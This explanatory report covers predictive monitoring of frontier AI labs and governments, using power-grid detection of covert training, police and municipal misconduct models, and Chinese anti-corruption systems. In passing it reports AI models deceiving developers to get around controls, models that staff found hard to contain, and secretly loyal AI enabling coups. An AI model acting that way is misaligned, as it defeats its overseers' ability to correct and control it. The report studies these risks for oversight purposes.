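# Predictive Monitoring of AI Labs and Governments: Who Holds the Data, Who Sets the Targets, and How Results Are Challenged

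## What predictive monitoring of institutions is

Predictive monitoring of institutions is the continuous use of data to estimate the chance that a company, agency or government has done, or will do, a specified thing, so that people know where to look. The body that runs the system is the monitor, and the organisation it watches is the monitored institution. Electricity utilities already use a simple form of the method on their own customers. It is less clear whether anyone could use it on governments or on frontier AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models). Nobody has built a full system for monitoring AI labs this way, so this report uses an invented case to show how the parts would fit together.

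Suppose a lab tells its regulator that one of its data centres only runs finished models for paying customers. The site holds 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this many chips draw about 130 megawatts. One spring, the site's power use stops following its customers' working hours and stays close to 130 megawatts all night. It also starts to rise and fall about once a second. In the same weeks, the lab hires forty engineers who specialise in large training runs, and none of its announced products seems to need them. A monitoring system compares this evidence with the lab's declarations and flags the site because the lab may be building a large model that it has told nobody about.

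### From data to consequence

Monitoring starts with data, and the lab does not control the most useful data here, which are the site's power readings. The data holder is the utility or whoever owns the meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains how these readings can reveal training. Training alternates between a power-hungry computing phase and a quieter phase in which the chips exchange results, and this cycle leaves a narrow line in the spectrum of the site's power draw. The paper's method caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. However, it was tested only on simulated data, and any other load with a similar cycle also triggers it.

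*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, suggests that states could use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals or hiring. Hiring new engineers proves very little on its own, but together with the pulse it makes an innocent explanation somewhat less likely.

The prediction target is the exact event whose chance the system estimates. A workable target might be "the lab is training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a site that it declared for customer use only". "The lab is hiding a dangerous model" would not work, because no meter measures danger. Undeclared training is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger that people care about. The figure of 10^26 comes from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, under which a model trained with more operations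 than that counts as a frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The target also determines how much time there is to detect the training. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that roughly 20,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^27 operations in two years. By the same arithmetic, the 100,000 chips in the invented case would pass the SB 53 threshold in about two weeks.

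The system uses the data to compute a score, such as a 70% chance that the target event is happening. That score is accurate only if the event turns out to be happening in about seven in ten cases that receive it. Somebody has to check this using cases whose outcome is known. The score may be about the future, but often, as in this example, it is about a present fact that someone has kept hidden.

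The monitor must also choose an alarm level, the score at which it flags a result. Parshall gives an example from the power grid. A building's load factor is its average load divided by its peak load. Most businesses have a load factor near 0.5 because they close at night, but a cluster of AI chips runs around the clock, so its load factor is higher. In a sample of 796 buildings with average loads above 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. An alarm level of 0.9 would therefore flag few ordinary buildings, and inspectors could visit them.

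A flag starts a human inquiry but doesn't establish that a lab broke a rule. If officials skip the inquiry and act on the score, they treat a prediction as a finding. In the invented case, an inspector asks for the site's job logs and interviews the people who run it. The inspector might learn that a large customer rented the chips to train its own model and the lab filled in the wrong form, or that someone ran a job that nobody declared. Any consequence comes after the inquiry and could be a corrected declaration, a fine or an order to stop. The lab can dispute each step that led to it.

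Utilities have for years monitored power use and acted on the results. Parshall reports that Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers to follow up on, chosen because their average load exceeded 3.8 kilowatts, about three times that of a typical American household. In 2018 the utility in Chelan County, Washington, looked for sustained spikes in use, found cryptocurrency mines in people's homes, and disconnected or fined customers who had exceeded their rated capacity. To detect theft, BC Hydro, in British Columbia, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded further down. Cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and the company eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%.

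These examples show that using data to flag cases for inquiry can work at scale, but they apply only partly to AI labs. Each utility held the data itself, an inspector could recognise a cannabis farm on sight, and the customers had much less power than the company monitoring them. A frontier lab's hidden model looks like any other file on a server, and the lab has lawyers and political allies.

### Base rate, precision and recall

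The value of a flag depends heavily on how rare the event is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. If 10,000 of them were declared free of large training runs but 100 of those were training in secret, the base rate, or the share of watched cases in which the event happens, would be 1%. In this example, the monitor judges each site once, using a detector as good as the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

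It flags 96 of the 100 guilty sites. That share, 96%, is its recall. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 honest sites, which makes 99 false alarms. Of 195 flags, 96 are right, so the precision is 49%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The detector stays the same in every row below, and only the number of guilty sites changes.

| Guilty sites among 10,000 | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
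|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 960 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 96 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

A monitor can truthfully claim that its detector catches 96% of offenders and still be wrong about most of the institutions it flags. Raising the alarm threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, because some real cases now fall below it.

Continuous monitoring also creates repeated chances for false alarms. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to a single five-minute recording, and a day contains 288 of them, so a monitor that tested each recording separately would flag an honest site about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by pooling a day of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole run. Anyone who quotes an error rate for a monitoring system should give the period it covers.

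### How it differs from audits, evaluations and reports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Auditors need access to the organisation to begin. Predictive monitoring usually relies on less detailed data about more institutions, and is used to guess where to send auditors. The two can complement each other. The paper warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and calls for continuous automated monitoring to catch the changes that make a finding out of date.

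Predictive monitoring concerns the conduct of the institution that owns a model, whereas a model evaluation tests the model itself. Labs and outside evaluators have concentrated on testing before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) considers this an inadequate framework for managing risk. Labs use their models in-house first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An evaluator can also test only the models a lab hands over, so an evaluation would miss the hidden model in the invented case.

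Incident reporting also depends on the lab, and it mostly comes after the event. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts New York and Illinois alongside California as states with laws on transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI. A predictive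 system could use all these reports and compare them with data from other sources, but a developer that has decided to hide something will leave it out of its reports.

An engineer who has seen a secret run is better evidence than any score computed from a power meter, and Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover covert projects. But somebody has to come forward. SB 53 gives its specific protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and the catastrophic risks it covers start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what reports from companies and insiders will lead to. Predictive monitoring doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to report, but it never provides the certainty of an eyewitness account.

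### Watching the powerful

Surveillance of people in power has an older literature. Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, formed the word from the French for "below" and "to watch" to name an inverse of the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Their best-known example is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, which led to the officers' trial and to serious debate about curbing police brutality. The writer David Brin had gone further in his book *The Transparent Society*, arguing that citizens and authorities should all be able to see one another. Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objected that this ignores power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases and open a record on you, but seeing the officer's card gives you nothing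 comparable. Schneier still favoured forced openness for governments, because it reduces the difference in power between them and the governed. Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* by asking who gets to define the dangerous elite, and suspected that elites would write the definition themselves.

Both men's points apply to AI labs. Data about a lab would narrow a gap in power if a newspaper or a civic group held it, but might widen one if it were held by a government that wants the lab's models for its own purposes.

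The argument for monitoring labs and governments in particular comes from work on how AI could concentrate power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI that outperforms top human experts could replace them with systems that obey one person or are secretly loyal to one. It could also give a few people exclusive use of the best tools for strategy, weapons design and hacking. Forethought sees the greatest risk in the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It therefore wants more government oversight of frontier projects, and wants developers to share information about how they use their computing power. Forethought does not propose predictive monitoring, but its analysis explains why such monitoring would have to cover governments as well as companies. The danger it describes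 depends on AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025.

The gap between what labs have and what outsiders can see has since grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check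 what they said about control. It is easier to accept that stronger internal models exist, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

If labs keep their best models in-house, much of the existing oversight doesn't apply to those models. SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, and it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A model used only inside the lab therefore never needs that report. The remaining oversight is a confidential summary of internal risks, which the lab writes itself.

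### Five premises

This makes predictive monitoring appealing, because it could use evidence that the lab does not write. The case for it requires all five of its premises to be true.

1. Serious misconduct leaves signs in data early enough for someone to act. The training run in the invented case could pass the legal line in about two weeks, so a flag in the third week would document the breach without preventing it.
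2. Someone with proper authority can define what the system should predict. This is Brin's question about who names the dangerous elite, in a practical form.
3. A monitor can reach the data without creating a worse concentration of power. Records detailed enough to reveal a hidden model would probably reveal trade secrets too, and perhaps which employees have been complaining.
4. People can correct errors without giving the monitored institution a veto. At a precision of 49% about half of all flags are wrong, so correction has to be routine, but a lab that could halt every inquiry by objecting would never face one.
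5. Others can keep the monitor itself in check. Whoever decides which labs and ministries fall under suspicion holds considerable power, and a head of state, one of the people Forethought worries about most, may well appoint that person.

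## What has been learned from predicting misconduct by police and officials

Police departments and town governments provide the best evidence on the first premise, that serious misconduct leaves signs in data early enough for someone to act. Both keep long records, and enough officers and mayors have misbehaved for researchers to compare predictions with what happened. But nearly all of this evidence concerns single officers, small towns or individual contracts, so it applies only partly to a frontier lab or a national ministry.

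### Chicago's police officers

An early intervention system is software that identifies officers who seem likely to get into trouble, so that a supervisor can offer them training or support. Chicago's police department must run one under a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement with the Illinois Attorney General. While helping the department build its system, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) tested how well such a system can predict misconduct, in *Predicting Police Misconduct*.

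The dataset contained 113,768 officer-years from 2010 to 2018, with 12,000 to 13,000 officers in each year. An officer-year is one officer's record at the end of one year, covering up to five years of complaints from citizens and supervisors, uses of force, arrests, attendance and assignments. The prediction target was on-duty misconduct in the following two years, defined as a sustained complaint (one that investigators found to be true) of excessive force, wrongful arrest or similar abuse. The base rate was 1.9% of officer-years.

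The model consisted of decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The researchers split the officers into three groups and scored each group with a model trained on the other two, so no model was trained on the officers it scored. If one officer with later misconduct and one without are picked at random, the model gives the first a higher score about 75% of the time (an AUC of about 0.75). Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

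Among the 1% of officers with the highest scores, 12.3% (the precision) had on-duty misconduct in the next two years, 6.7 times the average. The table applies the researchers' results at three alarm levels to a department of 12,000 officers, of whom 228 go on to commit recorded misconduct. Flagging the top 1% would pick out about 120 officers each year, of whom about 15 would be flagged correctly and about 105 would have no recorded misconduct in the next two years. The middle row uses a figure from the researchers' policy brief, *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (2024).

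| Officers flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (top 1%) | about 15 | 12% | 7% |
| 240 (top 2%) | about 23 | 10% | 10% |
| 600 (top 5%) | about 50 | 8% | 22% |

Flagging 600 officers still misses 78% of those who later commit misconduct. Stoddard and colleagues compare this with the "prevention paradox" in medicine, where most harm comes from the many people at ordinary risk because very few are at high risk.

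Whether a precision of 12% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. In Chicago, the plan was to help flagged officers. The researchers cite a trial in which officers learned to stop and reconsider how they had read a situation, and their use of force fell by 22%. An officer who takes such a course without needing it loses some time. Searching a company's offices because of a flag with the same precision would be much harder to defend.

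A much simpler method, ranking officers by the number of complaints against them in the past two years and flagging the top 5%, did nearly as well as the model. Its recall was about a quarter lower, roughly 16% instead of 22%. The researchers estimated that such a system would cost around $500,000. Counting complaints works because many minor complaints predict misconduct better than one serious incident does, and even complaints that investigators never sustained improve the prediction.

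Police officers often object that systems for predicting misconduct punish hard work, since officers who make more arrests attract more complaints. The objection has some merit, but in one study, activity and assignment explained less than half (41%) of the variation in on-duty risk scores. When the researchers adjusted the scores for both, 70% of the flagged officers stayed flagged, and the original scores were more accurate where the two versions disagreed.

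Errors in the records themselves would be harder to deal with. The department received about 2,915 on-duty complaints a year, and investigators sustained 3.1% of them. If officers with "clout" could get complaints dismissed, the model might learn to predict who lacks clout. Some of the 105 officers who appeared to be false alarms might also have done something wrong and got away with it.

A change in how Chicago handled complaints let researchers test this. From 2017, investigators sustained a much larger share of complaints, probably because officers now wore body cameras and the city had overhauled its investigating agency. The researchers trained one model on outcomes from before the change and another on later outcomes, then compared which officers each model flagged for 2017. Of the officers flagged by both models, 27% went on to commit recorded misconduct, compared with 22.1% of those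 flagged only by the later model and 6% of those flagged only by the earlier one. The base rate in that period was 2.9%.

The poorer records were therefore still useful for prediction, but a model trained on them missed a group of high-risk officers, whom the old investigations may well have let off. A system trained on past findings against AI labs could have the same problem, because a lab with good lawyers and political friends may have few findings against it.

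### Town governments in Brazil

Brazil kept clout from influencing whom it investigated by choosing municipalities by lottery. From 2003, the Controladoria Geral da União, an independent federal agency, used the national lottery's machinery to pick 50 to 60 municipalities in each round, excluding those with more than 500,000 inhabitants. Ten to fifteen auditors spent a couple of weeks in each town checking how it had spent federal money. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) reports 2,194 inspections between 2003 and 2011. The published audit reports include the auditors' exchanges with mayors about the allegations, so the towns had a chance to respond.

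Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, used these audits to train a model on town budgets. For each town and year, they collected 797 budget items from the Finance Ministry's public database. They trained the model to predict whether auditors had found severe irregularities such as illegal procurement, fraud, favouritism or over-invoicing. Auditors found these in 42% of towns at their first audit. A broader definition that included mismanagement covered 76%, which the researchers considered too common to be useful.

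The model classified 72% of cases correctly, while calling every town clean would have been right 58% of the time. Simple linear models did little better than chance, so the signal seems to lie in combinations of budget items. Because an audit finding covers a mayor's whole term, the same town can appear several times with the same label, and a model might get the label right by recognising the town. The researchers checked for this by keeping all of a town's years in either the training data or the test data, and performance was similar.

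They then simulated an agency that audits the towns with the highest scores. With the same number of audits, it would find 84% more corrupt towns than the lottery did, and a corrupt town's chance of an audit in a given year would rise from 3.6% to 6.7%. Alternatively, it could find as many corrupt towns as the lottery did with 45% fewer audits.

The Brazilian model's flags would be right far more often than the Chicago model's, mainly because the base rate is much higher in Brazil. The two models have similar AUCs, 0.78 for Brazil and 0.75 for Chicago. If random audits find corruption in 42% of Brazilian towns, targeted audits, which find 84% more, would find it in about 77%. In Chicago, 12% of the top flags were correct.

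The gain from targeting is less certain than the 84% figure suggests. An earlier draft, *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyzing Corruption in Local Public Finances* (2020), reported that targeting would find 126% more corrupt towns, with an accuracy of 76%. The journal version, *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (2025), reports "almost twice as many". All of these figures come from simulations on past data, from a time when mayors did not know that an algorithm would analyze their budgets.

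The simulated audits fell unevenly on Brazil's five main parties, so Ash and colleagues tested a version that audited every party at the same rate and found similar gains. Equal rates do not prove that a system is fair, because corruption may differ between parties, but they make it harder to use the system against the opposition.

Colonnelli, Gallego and Prem (2019), in *What Predicts Corruption?*, reached much higher accuracy with the same kind of audits. They used 147 local measures, including the number of businesses, bank lending, schooling and politics, for 1,084 towns the lottery selected between 2007 and 2014. They trained their models on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. Their best combination of models had an AUC of 0.98, a precision of 94% and a recall of 91%. Private business activity was the most useful group of measures and local politics the least.

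These results look too good to accept without question. The researchers called a town corrupt if its number of irregularities, divided by the town's size, was above the median. The strongest single predictor was the number of registered businesses, which is largely a measure of town size. Part of the model's success may therefore come from predicting how big a town is. A monitor that adopted this target could send its auditors to small towns.

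The lottery gave both teams three things that ordinary enforcement records lack: a measure of how common corruption was among all eligible towns, labels for places that nobody had suspected, and a fair sample for testing a model. *Predicting Politicians' Misconduct*, a study of Colombian mayors, had to rely instead on disciplinary prosecutions by the Inspector General. In such data, a mayor who was never prosecuted counts as clean even if he committed misconduct.

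An agency that moved entirely to targeted audits would gradually lose these advantages, because each new model would be trained only on data from places that an older model had flagged. The agency would be wiser to keep some audits random. The same applies to an inspectorate for data centres, which could visit a few sites chosen by lottery each year to estimate how often labs' declarations are false.

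Audits themselves seem to reduce corruption somewhat. After auditors found corruption in a town, its predicted probability of corruption fell by about 18 percentage points in the following years, from an average of 39.5%. Audits that found nothing had no such effect. Ash and colleagues measured this with their own model's scores, so some mayors may only have learned to make their budgets look less suspicious.

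### Zhejiang's supervision system

China has gone furthest in using such systems on officials. Its discipline inspection commissions investigate Communist Party members and public employees. They are a single organisation with both a Party name and a state name, as the translator Cowhig (2026) explains in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*. In 2021 the eastern province of Zhejiang launched a system for supervising local officials, and from 2022 it extended the system to 40 fields of government.

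*用AI查贪官* (2026), from the commentary column 马江博说趋势, quotes figures on the system from the discipline commission's own newspaper. The system links 153 databases, holds 6.4 billion records of official decisions and runs more than 2,900 models. By August 2025 it had produced 198,000 red alerts, and officials reported that 73% of them were verified. The alerts led to 59,000 leads for investigators, and the province recovered 1.4 billion yuan.

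The "models" here are usually quite simple and mostly match records against rules that people wrote. Officials drew up about 300 rules from the methods used in more than 1,000 past cases. Large language models mostly help with guidance and paperwork. For example, a platform in Hangzhou's Yuhang district, which 赵 and 宋 (2026) describe in *一张“全国卷” 同答清廉题*, raises an alert when somebody rents out collectively owned property for 30% less than the average of the previous three years. A low rent makes a corrupt deal more likely, but nobody has calculated by how much, so the alert doesn't come with a probability.

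Simple rules can still find things that no single office would notice. In Xiangshan county, in the city of Ningbo, a village official drew a government subsidy while claiming more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefit. Each payment looked proper to the department that made it. The system found the overlap by comparing the two lists, and the official had to repay the money.

The 73% of alerts that were verified come to about 145,000 of the 198,000, but the system yielded only 59,000 leads. Unless officials often combined several alerts into one lead, more than 85,000 verified alerts were never passed on for investigation. "Verified" may often mean only that the records really did conflict, which a clerk's typing error or a late payment could cause. If leads are counted instead of verified alerts, the success rate is about 30%.

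Elsewhere in China, the share of alerts that become leads varies widely. In Wuhan, a system that watches housing repair funds produced 260 alerts and 65 leads, or 25%. Its best-known find was a building firm with only a few employees and no construction crew, which had won repair jobs on 116 housing estates for 66 million yuan. In Jingmen, according to an essay that Cowhig translated, 43 models flagged over 3,900 entries, which gave investigators 85 leads, or about 2%. These systems watch different things and may count alerts differently, but a range from 2% to 30% still makes a single provincial figure hard to interpret.

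A larger problem is that the discipline commissions raise the alerts, check them and publish the results. An official who checks an alert knows that the system has already flagged someone, and the commission has an interest in showing that its system works. In Brazil and Chicago, by contrast, the predictions could not influence the findings they were tested against. Brazil's audits were assigned by lottery, and Chicago's investigators had decided the complaints before any model scored the officers.

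The same weakness affects a system that Zhejiang's water authority uses to help experts judge construction bids. *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (吉, 2026) reports that in one pilot the average gap between the experts' scores and the AI's fell by more than 75%, to 5.1%. But the authority reviews large deviations and can enter them in the experts' supervision and credit records. Experts who want to avoid this will stay close to the AI's score, so the narrow gap is weak evidence that the AI judges bids well.

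Zhejiang's published figures also don't include recall, the share of actual misconduct that the system caught. Recall can't be estimated by checking only the alerts. An outside body could get much better numbers by re-examining a random sample of verified alerts, dismissed alerts and cases that raised no alert. Its reviewers would have to do this without knowing which was which.

One Chinese city has gone beyond individual officials and scores whole institutions. 中国纪检监察报's *科技赋能政治监督* (2026) describes a system that collects more than 57,000 pieces of data from 27 public bodies to monitor the "political ecology" of the city's Party committees. It gives each committee an index and a profile of its main problems, grades alerts by risk and sends them quickly to the committee concerned. This is closer in form to monitoring a lab or a ministry than the systems in Chicago and Brazil are. But nobody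 can check whether a committee's "political ecology" was bad the way an auditor can check an invoice, so the accuracy of such an index is close to untestable.

### Feng Jiang and the old tenders

Public tenders suit this kind of monitoring because every bid produces many documents. Chinese officials like to cite a case from Jiangshan, a small city in Zhejiang, where 26 companies had bid for a contract to light up the city centre. *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (吕, 2026) describes what happened when the local discipline commission ran the data again several years later.

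The experts had scored the winning company far above average on qualifications and technical strength, though it was unremarkable in both. The system raised alerts for unfair experts and for collusion between bidders. Investigators then looked into the people around the contract and identified Feng Jiang, an official who had worked for the city's investment company and whom the system had not named. They found that the winning company's owner had paid 500,000 yuan for Feng to put in a word with the person in charge of the tender. They then checked other projects Feng had taken part in and found more. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to two years and six months in prison for taking bribes.

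Feng had believed that nobody would find out about something that only two people knew. The case shows that a bribe can leave traces in data even when the bribe itself goes unrecorded, but the alert came years after the city had awarded the contract. It is also a single success that the central discipline commission chose to publicise in January 2026, so it can't be used to estimate how many honest tenders looked just as odd.

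During 2026 several provinces began to re-examine old tenders in bulk. A model in Hefei, Anhui's capital, had checked more than 200,000 bid documents by June and helped the police solve 324 cases of collusion. In September, Anhui ordered a review of every construction project since 2021, with people and AI checking each one. A platform in Shanghai reviewed 12,000 past projects in the months after its trial began on 28 May. 中国新闻周刊's *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (2026) adds that the customs service applies 65 screening models to more than 40,000 projects.

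These totals measure effort more than accuracy. A count of 324 solved cases would suggest a much more accurate model if Hefei's had raised 400 alerts than if it had raised 40,000. The human checks are also hard to interpret. Xinhua's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (2026) reports that Hefei's model assessed a tender for lifts in 15 minutes, a task that normally takes five experts three and a half hours, and that the panel unanimously approved its conclusions. But the panel was reviewing the AI's findings, so its members had not reached the same answer independently.

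Jiangxi province has extended its review of bids from three years to thirteen, back to November 2012. It can go back that far because China began to introduce electronic tendering that year. According to 马江博说趋势 (2026), in *招投标倒查13年，问责大潮来了*, the platforms kept each bid's internet address, upload time, number of edits, and the code of the machine that produced it. With these records, a reviewer can easily spot three supposedly rival bids from one office building. Jiangxi also told 11,492 construction firms to contact the authorities within ten working days to have their bids checked, or lose access to the public trading platform. A firm can therefore lose access without being flagged if it fails to respond.

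Heavy monitoring also changes how honest people behave. Wang Conghu, a professor at Renmin University who has studied procurement for more than twenty years, told 凤凰网 in *AI抓贪官,找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026) that some public bodies now hesitate even to hold ordinary meetings with companies. That may prevent some bribes, but it may also keep an engineer from asking a supplier whether the specification makes sense. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) quotes Yang Weidong, a law professor who wants clear limits on how investigators use the technology and strict compliance with China's data protection law.

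### What the cases have in common

All of these systems monitor a large number of similar units. Chicago has more than 12,000 officers, Brazil has over 5,500 municipalities, and 陈 (2026) reports in *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”* that a system in Guangzhou has screened more than 138,000 projects for over 80 signs of risk. The similarity of the units matters as much as their number, because a suspicious lighting contract can be identified by comparing it with thousands of other contracts.

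Misconduct is also frequent enough for a model to learn from. In Chicago's data, only 1.9% of officer-years are followed by a sustained complaint, but that is still roughly 2,000 officer-years. Stoddard and colleagues cut their sample down to the size of smaller police departments and found that the machine-learning models became substantially worse. They concluded that a small department may not have enough data for a model to predict better than a plain count of complaints.

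Finally, the data come from records kept for another purpose. Brazilian towns reported their budgets to the Finance Ministry, and Chinese firms uploaded bids to win contracts. People have less reason to disguise such records than ones they know a monitor will read. The records are also hard to avoid creating, since a firm that uploads nothing cannot win a tender. The comparison with AI labs and national governments is therefore strongest for things they do often and have to document anyway, such as buying equipment or paying contractors.

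## Why AI labs and national governments are harder to predict

Chicago's researchers could learn from roughly 2,000 officer-years that ended in recorded misconduct. Nobody will have nearly that many examples for frontier AI labs, because only a handful exist.

Suppose a monitor watches eight labs and scores each one every quarter, which gives 32 cases a year. In 5% of these cases, the lab is hiding something serious. The system flags 80% of the bad cases and 10% of the honest ones. These rates are only illustrative, and they make the system far better than Chicago's model. In an average year, the monitor can expect:

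- real events: 32 × 0.05 = 1.6
- correct flags: 1.6 × 0.80 = 1.28
- false flags: 30.4 × 0.10 = 3.04
- precision: 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 3.04) = about 30%

The monitor would open about four inquiries a year, and usually one of them would find something. That may be acceptable, but the monitor would struggle to check whether its system performs this well. To estimate recall to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs about 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² = 61 real events. At 1.6 events a year, that takes 38 years, and even a margin of twenty points would take almost ten.

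Five years of monitoring would cover about eight events. If the monitor caught six of them, its true recall could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. About one year in five would have no events, and a monitor that never flagged anything would have a perfect record in those years. The real uncertainty is even larger, because this calculation treats every quarter as independent. If a lab hides one project for a year, the four bad quarters that result amount to only one piece of evidence.

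A monitor can get more cases by watching smaller units, such as the thousands of large data centres, since a secret training run has to happen in one or more of them. But some serious misconduct happens once, in a head office, such as when executives decide to leave a bad test result out of a report. Prediction also saves less work when there are so few labs. Brazil's auditors had to choose among thousands of towns, whereas inspectors could visit all eight labs every quarter with 32 visits a year.

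### Changing conduct and hidden outcomes

A monitor that waited 38 years would have mostly useless data, because labs change too quickly. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes how this problem affected the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. Its training data covered 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The tool's risk thresholds were badly wrong there, and courts detained too many people.

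AI labs' behaviour could change substantially within a year or two. A long gap between releases might once have suggested that a lab was in trouble. If labs start to keep their best models for internal use, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing in November 2026, long gaps will become normal, and a system trained on older data would flag labs for ordinary behaviour. The monitor needs recent data to keep its system up to date, but with only eight labs, recent data alone would be too little to test it.

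Outcomes can also stay hidden, and a case that nobody investigates never gets a reliable label. For example, Upstart, an online lender that Wang and colleagues discuss, knows whether its borrowers repaid but can't know whether the applicants it rejected would have.

Suppose the monitor of the eight labs investigates only the cases its system flags. It finds 1.28 events a year and never hears about the other 0.32. Because the system flagged every event in the monitor's records, its recall appears to be 100%, and would still appear so if the true figure were 20%. When the monitor retrains the system on these records, it trains the system to classify the labs it missed as honest.

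Random audits avoided this problem in Brazil, but they would work very slowly here. About 28 cases would go unflagged each year, and an event would occur among them about once every three years. If a monitor inspected eight of these cases at random each year and never overlooked anything, it would find a missed event about once every eleven years.

Institutions also respond to being watched. A lab that hears about a flag may stop a secret run before the inspector arrives, and the monitor will then record a false alarm. It may also learn to avoid whatever the system measures. Wang and colleagues give a medical example of how earlier interventions distort data. An algorithm for predicting which patients would return to hospital rated those with asthma as lower risk, because doctors were more likely to put them in intensive care, where they received better treatment. A system for monitoring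 AI labs could rate a dangerous kind of project as safe because regulators have always watched such projects closely.

### Forecasts of coups, massacres and democratic decline

National governments are easier to study than labs in some ways. There are nearly 200 of them, their records go back a long way, and a coup is much harder to hide than a training run. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses a dataset of 10,764 country-years, of which 839, or about 8%, had a coup attempt. Forecasts of coup attempts show roughly how well prediction works when outcomes are harder to hide.

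One of the most open accounts is *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model*, from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project. It reports a 2020 test of the museum's system for predicting new mass killings within a country over the next two years. The model uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with about 30 possible risk factors. The project applied it to the years since 1994, which included 4,169 country-years and 33 new mass killings.

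The model's AUC was 0.85, higher than those of the models for Chicago's police and Brazil's towns. For 21 of the 33 mass killings, the country was on the model's yearly list of the 30 most at risk before the killing began. With the alarm level set at a 4% risk, the model caught 71% of the killings but produced about twenty false alarms for each one. Only three mass killings had begun since the project started publishing forecasts in 2015, which the project considers too few to judge the model's live performance.

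Some of the strongest risk factors are a large population, high infant mortality and a history of mass killing. These change slowly, so the model is better at identifying which countries are at risk than when they are most at risk. It also missed twelve mass killings, including three in Somalia and Syria for which the project lacked the data to make any forecast. A government in serious trouble may well stop producing reliable statistics when a monitor most needs them.

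Even high-ranked countries have fairly low risks. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports that the project's December 2025 ranking placed India fourth of 168 countries, with an estimated 7.5% chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026.

Coup forecasters have the same difficulty. In *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, Ward and Beger (2017) describe forecasts they had made since 2014 for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. They estimated the chance that a coup, rebellion or protest would remove a country's leader within six months. They combined seven statistical models, each based on a different explanation for such removals, and report high accuracy on data not used to build the models. An earlier version, in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), was based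 on only 45 such removals over 13 years.

After Houthi rebels forced out Yemen's president in early 2015, forecasters checked what they had predicted. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) shows that the highest risk they had given any country for that half-year was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso. Forecasts this low may be sound, and one surprise can't refute them, but they give an official very little reason to act.

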